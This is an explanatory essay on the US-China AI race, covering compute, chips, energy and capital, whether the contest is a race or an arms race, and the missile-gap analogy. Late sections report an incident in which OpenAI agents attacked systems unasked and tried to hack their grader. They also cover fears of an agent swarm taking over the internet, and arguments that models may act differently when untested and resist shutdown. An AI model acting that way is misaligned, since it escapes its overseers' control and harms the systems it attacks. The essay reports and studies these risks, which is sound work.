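# The US-China AI Race: Speed, Safety and Denial as Meanings of Leadership

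## The two countries and the inputs to AI

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global (2026). Politicians and executives, most of them American, have for years described the two countries as racing each other to argue for military budgets, trade restrictions and lighter regulation. They agree much less about what would count as winning. Michael Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, suggested that China may be running on a different course. Judging such claims requires knowing what it takes to build an advanced AI model and which country has those inputs.

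### What a frontier model takes

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), and trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and computer code. Training adjusts the numbers slightly after each wrong prediction. Further training rewards useful answers and success at tasks such as repairing a program. Training uses processing power, and so does every answer the finished model gives its users.

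Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. A developer short of compute trains fewer and smaller models, and can serve fewer people with the ones it has.

No country makes the best of these chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength, to print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Several American firms and Japanese ones such as Tokyo Electron supply other chipmaking tools. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

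China is trying to build nearly all of this at home. Kyle Chan (2026) described the state of this effort in April in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee. Domestic chips made up almost 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from the electronics company Huawei, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Individual Chinese chips remain well behind, so Huawei wires large numbers of them into a single system, which uses more electricity for the same work. Manufacturing is the tighter constraint. Chinese chip factories can't buy EUV machines, so they print fine patterns in several passes with older-generation equipment, and each extra pass spoils more chips and raises the cost of the good ones.

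The United States in turn depends on China, which dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and graphite and the processing of heavy rare earths. Chips, sensors and batteries require these materials. Froman contrasted Washington's ability to withhold today's chips with Beijing's ability to make future chips much harder to build.

The American advantage is widest in capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. Chan put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, and the plans Fortune listed in October for the same four companies total as much as $740 billion. These comparisons of private money leave out the Chinese state, which among other things has set up a $138 billion venture fund with robotics as one of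 its main targets.

The two countries are much closer in skilled people. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and China accounts for 41 percent of the most influential papers in the Stanford index. Neither figure directly measures national strength, because many researchers who grew up and studied in China work for American laboratories.

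Data is harder to count. Developers in both countries can collect text from the public internet, though American companies face copyright claims over it. OpenAI has cited competition with China as a reason for Washington to loosen copyright rules. China may be strongest in data from industry. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, lists "abundant sector-specific data" among the country's advantages. Chinese local governments have also helped set up laboratories where human operators steer robots to produce training data that developers cannot collect from websites.

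China has an advantage in electricity. The largest American data centres are reaching a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, and the International Energy Agency expects data centres to take roughly 9 percent of US electricity demand by 2030. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has added as much as the American grid's total capacity. About 80 percent of the 2025 addition was solar and wind, which produce less energy per gigawatt over a year than gas or nuclear plants, so the raw figure somewhat overstates China's advantage. The advantage is still real, because slow permits and grid connections delay American construction.

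A developer can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, which matters for any policy that targets only one. Chinese laboratories, short of compute, have put unusual effort into efficiency. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters process each fragment of text. Others store the parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory at some risk to quality. American laboratories use both methods too, but Chan argues that they are closer to a necessity for Chinese laboratories. Chan lists them, along with chip smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, among the likely reasons Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones.

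### Terms that recur in the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. It has no agreed test, and Froman wonders how anyone will know when a developer has built it. The usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with uses in many sectors more than a threshold to cross first.

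Some definitions of AGI, including Froman's, also require that the system improve itself, but that idea is better kept separate. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. It is partial when engineers have a model write code or run experiments for its successor, and full when the AI does all of this without human help. Much of the case for being first rests on the possibility that a developer who reached the full form could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one, since better AI would do the research that produces better AI. The same possibility frightens some people who want their own country to win. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to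 imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt on their own machines. The developer can't recall it after release. Most of the top American models are closed, meaning that customers pay to send questions to a computer the developer controls. Many Chinese companies, faced with American curbs on high-end chips, have instead concentrated on dozens of open models built on what the German broadcaster DW (2026) calls "good enough" technology.

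Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company may do this with its own models to get a smaller, cheaper version. The dispute between the two countries is about distillation without permission, in which a rival uses many disguised accounts to collect a model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described such campaigns, and Anthropic has attributed some to Chinese laboratories, including the start-up DeepSeek. Chan told Congress that the campaigns are serious and that the United States should prevent them, but that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and can't fully explain Chinese progress.

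An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. If the government refuses the licence, the control works as a ban. American controls can also cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which let the first Trump administration stop TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, from producing chips for Huawei. China drew up a similar rule in the autumn of 2025 for foreign products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese heavy rare earths.

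On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in executive branch documents, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published the same day. The legal meaning did not change. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, SI under the order is whatever US law already defines as AI, which includes quite modest software for making predictions or recommendations. AI researchers use "superintelligence", normally one word, for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, so an American document from late 2026 about "super intelligence" may not be about such a system. Giella found federal agencies mixing the old and new terms on the same web page, and California has ordered its own agencies to keep the old one. According to the White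 House, Chinese President Xi Jinping accepted the new wording at a Washington summit that September. The two governments also agreed there on a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### How the talk of a race arose

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an American body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition and called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

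The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. According to Transformer, part of the motive was a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump returned to office. R1 came close to American models at lower cost and shook stock markets around the world. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, took R1 as evidence that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. The race was official doctrine by July 2025, when the administration declared in the first line of its AI Action Plan that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

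Transformer tells this history to criticize technology companies, which it says promoted the race story because it brought them contracts and lighter regulation. The sequence of events is the same whether or not that explanation is right. The companies' motives also don't show whether the story is true, since people can profit from an accurate warning.

### December 2026, and four meanings of leadership

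American companies have the most capable AI models and have led the research group Epoch AI's index without a break since 2023. They also have far more compute and money. Chinese models are some months behind. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek's V4 about eight months back. Sources disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported the smallest gap on record in October, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. China has the strongest open-weight models, abundant new electricity and a large manufacturing base for using AI, but it remains short of advanced chips.

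Which country this picture puts ahead depends on what leadership means, and people in the debate use the word in four ways.

Leadership can mean building the most advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China to AGI because "the free world's very survival is at stake".

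Sacks judges the race by adoption, the spread of AI into ordinary use. He said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that measure, even a very capable model counts for little if nobody abroad uses it.

Others judge leadership by what the rival lacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for tighter export controls, and his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a strategy in which allied democracies build quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Amodei wants denial as a means of staying first, but a rival kept short of chips might still catch up through efficiency or chips of its own.

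The last meaning ties leadership to safety, so a country leads well only if its AI advances no faster than its ability to control the results. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace come close to this view. Officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the US-China race, and they reply, "Artificial intelligence is winning, and we're nowhere near ready".

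## Is it a race, or an arms race?

Three of these four ideas of leadership assume a rival to beat, and people who hold them often call the contest a race or an arms race. The two terms mean different things, so one can fit where the other doesn't.

A race is a competition with a prize that only the first to finish gets. It needs a finish line, and the order of arrival has to matter more than how well each competitor does. In a patent race, for example, two firms work on the same drug, the first to file gets the patent, and the other may have wasted its money even if it was only a week behind. Most business competition isn't a race in this sense, since the world's second-largest carmaker still sells many cars.

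An arms race is a military build-up in which each side arms because the other does. It can go on for decades without a finish line. Scholars of international relations usually add a test of scale to exclude routine purchases of equipment. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending in two or more countries at once, caused by their military rivalry and not by domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable power and foreign policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. The standard examples are the British and German navies before 1914 and the American and Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War.

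"Technology race" is a looser term for the drive to get ahead in an emerging technology, whether or not anyone is buying weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one model that combines the mutual fear of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover rewards of a patent race.

### Weapons, products and AGI

Military AI is the obvious candidate for an arms race, but it has so far failed Wallace's spending test, which applies to military spending as a whole. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. On a narrower count, the Pentagon's AI request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, or about 31 percent a year. Even with such fast growth, AI is too small a share of the budget to change the total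 much. China's announced military budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but short of an arms race. The Trump administration sought about 13 percent more for fiscal 2026, much of it for ships, missile defence and nuclear forces. AI may therefore not be the main reason if the two countries do come to meet Wallace's standard.

A spending test may also suit software badly, because private companies pay for most AI development and the military can then buy access to models that already exist. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recounts that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in this year's war with Iran, alongside Maven, a targeting system from the defence contractor Palantir. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force. He has also called military AI a race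 in which "speed wins", and has argued that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims don't quite match those of its users. So the motive of an arms race is present, at least on the American side, even though the spending isn't.

Commercial AI looks much less like a race. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, proposes revenue and market share as the best measures of success, and a company or country can do well on both from second place. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that AI products show few network effects. A telephone network becomes more valuable as more people join it, which protects whoever grew first. Chatbots mostly lack this protection, and customers switch when a rival is cheaper or better. However, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem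 to set global standards, which can outlast the product that established them. Even then, the outcome would depend on how widely each country's AI spread, and a late starter could still win.

Only the pursuit of AGI could be a race in the strict sense, and only if the first to build it would gain a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Even then, the race might not be between the two countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing one another to build AGI, rather than racing China, whose leaders have not made it a national priority.

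### Why second place might mean defeat

Many American politicians assume there is a prize for winning the AI race. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "it's game over". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and educationally. They make a good case against falling far behind, but they don't explain why a close second would be fatal.

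Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, comes nearer to an explanation. This spring Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker needs only one such flaw, but a defender has to find and fix them all. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. During that time, one country could in principle break into its rival's systems faster than the rival could repair them. This argument holds even if the race has no finish line, as long as there is a period when attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them and one side is better at attacking.

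Ferguson compares the situation to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks Xi could reasonably fear an American strike and act first, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan's trade and with it the supply of advanced chips.

The atomic comparison supports the other side of the argument at least as much. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and was not defeated. The United States didn't use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, and Soviet spies helped end the monopoly early. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes from this that a lead in superintelligence would also be temporary unless it were immediately decisive. Ferguson answers that American restraint in the 1940s was striking and that Xi can't count on the same restraint now. That gives China good reason to be afraid,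 but it doesn't show that coming second means defeat.

The conclusions people draw from this belief also matter. Ferguson considers the race real and concludes that the two governments should negotiate AI arms control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the assumptions behind racing undermine the case for it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back but will do so only if it trusts the other.

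### No finish line, and knowledge that leaks

Critics of the label argue that it doesn't fit the nature of AI. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are general-purpose technologies with military uses, rather than to a missile or a tank. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI has no endpoint like the space race's Moon landing, because each new capability leads to another.

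A country can fall badly behind even when a technology has no finish line, as Scharre's own history shows. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods. By 1900 it produced 6 percent, while Europe's share had grown from about a quarter to 62 percent. China suffered because it barely industrialised. Germany industrialised after Britain and still became a great power. The nineteenth century therefore gives countries much more reason to fear missing a technology altogether than to fear coming second.

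Arbel and Tokson's other main objection is that AI knowledge spreads so quickly that speeding up can speed up a rival too. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Earlier language models mostly answered immediately, but o1 used extra computing to reason before it replied. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but competitors still learned the most useful fact, that the approach worked at scale, and put their effort into it. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later.

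Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last much longer, and that extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft have stayed in few hands for decades because they depend on factories, capital and practical skill that nobody can copy from a paper. They treat AI as different, but AI depends on manufacturing as well as ideas. The ideas behind a model spread within months, while the machines that print its chips have not reached China. This is probably a large part of why Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones without catching up. The quick spread of ideas makes a permanent American lead unlikely, though it doesn't guarantee that China will catch up.

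Most scholars who have considered the question side with the critics. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement that US-China AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is not a weapon. Many of these scholars prefer "technology race", and several accept that it could include an arms race in military uses of AI. The review does not cover the whole discipline, but scholars who draw on nuclear history might be expected to favour the arms-race label more than most. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) suggests "geopolitical innovation race" instead. Both phrases are less catchy than "arms race", but either describes the present competition better. That competition could still include a strict race to AGI if getting there first would bring a decisive advantage, which is unproven.

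### A story that could make itself true

The choice of label matters because it can affect what people do. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one. Both can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and the talk may do this before anyone has started to race.

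Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, as a military example of the dangers of haste. Pressed for time, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so this kind of haste can arise without a foreign rival. Scharre worries that belief in an AI race would add to pressures that armed forces already handle badly.

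Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, has since made a bolder claim in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", arguing that China is not racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the chapter's conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The claim does not extend to ordinary rivalry, some of which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call inevitable in their Wire China article.

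"When the Chips Are Down", a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors released in April 2026, traces how technology companies promoted the race. One co-author retold its argument in Transformer, citing a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Eight years after the warning, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project.

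The idea also passed from companies to legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses first tied unhindered AI development to American values and to rivalry with other countries, and that several senators then took up the connection. This order suggests that the witnesses influenced the senators, although senators who already feared China would have needed little persuading.

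The story of a race can be true even if companies profit from telling it. Transformer's article acknowledges that some promoters of the race are sincere. The companies' interests also differ, since Anthropic uses the race to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia uses it to argue for selling American chips more widely. Still, a company's word is weaker evidence when it has a motive, so the claim needs support from elsewhere, preferably from China. The evidence from China is mixed. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before most of the American campaign, so US companies did not invent Chinese ambition. But they may have invented the idea that China is racing to superintelligence, because a country can want to lead in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first.

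Even a false story could become true through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less safe isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides poorer with the same balance of power, or facing a worse kind of war. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions because they are faster, the other may feel forced to follow, even if both would rather keep people in charge.

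Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race creates this dilemma. Washington declares a race and invests to win it, Beijing sees the investment as a threat and spends more, and Washington then points to the Chinese spending as proof. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a similar "snowball effect" between American technology controls and Chinese retaliation, and warns that China may look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

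The evidence that words alone can start this cycle is thin. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, attended a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the AI Action Plan appeared. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails, but this is one person's account. Chip controls gave Beijing a reason to build its own chip supply regardless of what American politicians called the contest. The talk of a race hasn't ruled out cooperation either, since the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents this September. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

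### The missile gap

Rendall and colleagues liken the AI lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information, an interest in competition and a habit of exaggerating foreign threats. The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a good test of the comparison.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959. In August 1958 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about missile production. The US Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, gave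 some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. John F. Kennedy made the feared missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the country without finding the missiles, but the flights were secret and their coverage was patchy. Corona, a spy satellite that first returned film in August 1960, could photograph far more. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians have since put the true number nearer four, which means the United States was ahead.

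The American build-up went ahead anyway. Kennedy's administration accelerated programmes it had inherited, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Fear of the gap was only one cause. The Air Force had asked for several thousand of the main new missile, the Minuteman, and the final figure of 1,000 was partly a compromise. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more ICBMs than the United States, roughly a decade later than Americans had feared in 1958. The size of the American force helped to drive the Soviet expansion, as did the Soviet Union's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

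Critics of AI race talk have this pattern in mind, and it shows that a false belief about a rival can set off spending that continues after the evidence has changed. The comparison with AI fails in several ways, though. American officials in 1958 believed they were behind, while today they mostly believe, correctly, that they are ahead. The dispute now is over what China intends, which satellites can't reveal in the way they can reveal the number of launchers.

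Chinese AI also exists, unlike most of the Soviet missiles that the US feared. Outsiders can test DeepSeek's open-weight models, as the US government has done. Rendall and colleagues rightly warn that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Neither side can be sure what unreleased systems the other has. Still, an error as large as mistaking four missiles for 500 would be hard to sustain about a product that the rival gives away.

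The missile gap offers less guidance on what would happen if the fear faded. Governments ordered the missiles, and nobody had another use for them. American companies are building data centres to serve paying customers and beat one another, so much of the construction would continue if China dropped out. The release of o1 also showed DeepSeek which approach to pursue, whereas deploying Minuteman missiles did nothing to help Soviet engineers build their own.

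## Leadership as being first at the frontier

Racing for the frontier makes sense only if the first country to arrive gets something that the second doesn't. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. AI will soon speed up its own development.
2. Once that happens, a lead of a few months will grow.
3. A large enough lead gives its holder power over rivals.
4. Rivals can't copy or steal the leader's advances in time.
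5. The leader stays in control of what it builds.

If all five premises hold, the first country to finish gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion about a 33 percent chance. A one-in-three chance that a hostile state comes to dominate the world would justify a lot of effort, but much less recklessness than a near-certainty would.

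### From "Situational Awareness" to autumn 2026

Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024. He expected automated researchers to compress about a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, after which even a short lead could decide a war. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he also wanted the United States far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on aligning its AI. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

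Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October 2024. It proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly and withhold chips from adversaries, a strategy it called an "entente", a word for an alliance of friendly powers. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that adversaries would eventually find it better to join on the coalition's terms than to keep competing. His plan depends less on the second premise than Aschenbrenner's does, because even a temporary lead might be enough to build the coalition.

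The idea quickly reached the U.S. government. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

By autumn 2026 Amodei thought the first premise was already true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He concluded that developers should slow down, but in a way that keeps the American lead. In July his company had called for extending that lead through tighter export controls, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. So the most prominent advocate of being first no longer argues for maximum speed, but for preserving the distance between the two countries.

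Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes two camps. Anthropic and many China hawks think the United States has only months to use its lead in compute before full recursive self-improvement, and can slow down only if China does too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others in the technology industry see self-improvement as another step in normal development. The two camps disagree mostly about the second premise.

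### Where the premises are open to attack

Hardly anyone disputes that AI already contributes to AI research, but it is uncertain whether the gains will be sudden. Rhodium Group considers full recursive self-improvement not yet possible. Gains could stay gradual because research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments are limited by the supply of chips. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These opinions are informed but predate the latest models. They support the first premise better than the second, because research could accelerate equally in every country without widening anyone's lead.

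Physical bottlenecks weaken the third premise. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, and Paul Scharre have pointed out that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. A new missile defence, for example, has to be built before it can stop missiles. China, with its larger manufacturing base, might turn a copied design into equipment sooner than the country that invented it. This objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories, and there a few months with a model like Mythos could matter a great deal.

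Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle to dominance. Some proponents of racing think superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence planned them. Even an attack that destroyed 98 percent of a force of 600 warheads would leave 12, enough to destroy several cities. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a fair reason for humility, but the attacking government would be uncertain too, and would have to risk its cities on a plan it couldn't test. The leader might still gain enormous wealth and excellent intelligence about its rivals, but that falls well short of dominance.

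DeepSeek needed only four months to follow OpenAI's o1, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. But copying may be getting harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking such distillation. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Both claims come from unnamed people, and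 Z.ai released a different model, GLM-5.4, that same week, but the fourth premise still looks stronger than it did in the summer.

Amodei now worries most about the last premise. If the leader loses control of its AI, no one holds the lead. This summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

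Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. This requires the government to know roughly how large its lead is and be willing to give some of it up. It has the least reason to do so if it believes that a lead of a few months will decide the race.

### Overtaken, at war or out of control

Rendall and colleagues use these doubts to argue against racing at all. In their October 2026 paper, they warn that a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races.

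They give the least space to the danger that the United States will be overtaken. They write that at most one country can win, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. This argument is weak by itself, because a country that declines to race can be overtaken too. It is stronger when combined with their view that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence but might start if American policy provoked it, because the United States could then lose to a competitor it had created.

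They describe several ways the race could lead to war. Competition would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear-armed state that was falling behind might let AI make launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. Because AI is hard to count, both sides could expect to win a war, and one of them might not know that a cyberattack had already crippled its defences. A state could also attack to stop its rival from finishing first.

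The paper gives good reasons to doubt this last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture either government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the temptation to attack would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis because it is already disputed and makes most of the world's advanced chips.

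This second danger doesn't depend on the five premises being true, because Beijing may act on the mere belief that an American superintelligence could disarm China.

They consider loss of control the worst danger. Training rewards an AI for what it does and reveals little about why it does it, so a system may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. An AI with almost any goal would have some use for more resources and a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and it could harm people without intending to. In the same 2023 survey, 40 percent of researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043.

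The authors argue that a race would make this worse by shortening the time available for alignment research, pulling money and staff away from it, increasing secrecy and tempting developers to loosen restraints. The least careful developer could well finish first. They quote a 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind.

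They are equally sceptical of Aschenbrenner's plan for a strong America to impose safety on the world. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first, that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and that an American government would care about a safety regime once it was ahead. They see little sign of such concern in the current administration. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home.

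They make a modest proposal, preferring alignment research, done jointly where possible and shared in any case, to limits on AI development. They doubt that such limits would hold forever, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The United States similarly shared safety technology during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would also have been a disaster for Americans.

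The paper argues from other people's research and doesn't measure how much racing reduces safety. Its argument also depends heavily on its reading of China, which is based on the Chinese government's public statements and actions. If China were secretly racing, American restraint would increase the risk of China overtaking the United States. Even then, sharing alignment methods would make sense, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI.

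### Measuring the lead

Many reports give the capability gap as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported that the best American model led by 2.7 percent as of March, and that Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed". The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early this year, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily, a state-run newspaper. Stanford and Bloomberg must be measuring different things, since in the spring Stanford found almost no gap while Bloomberg still found a substantial one. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, put the March gap at 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the measure.

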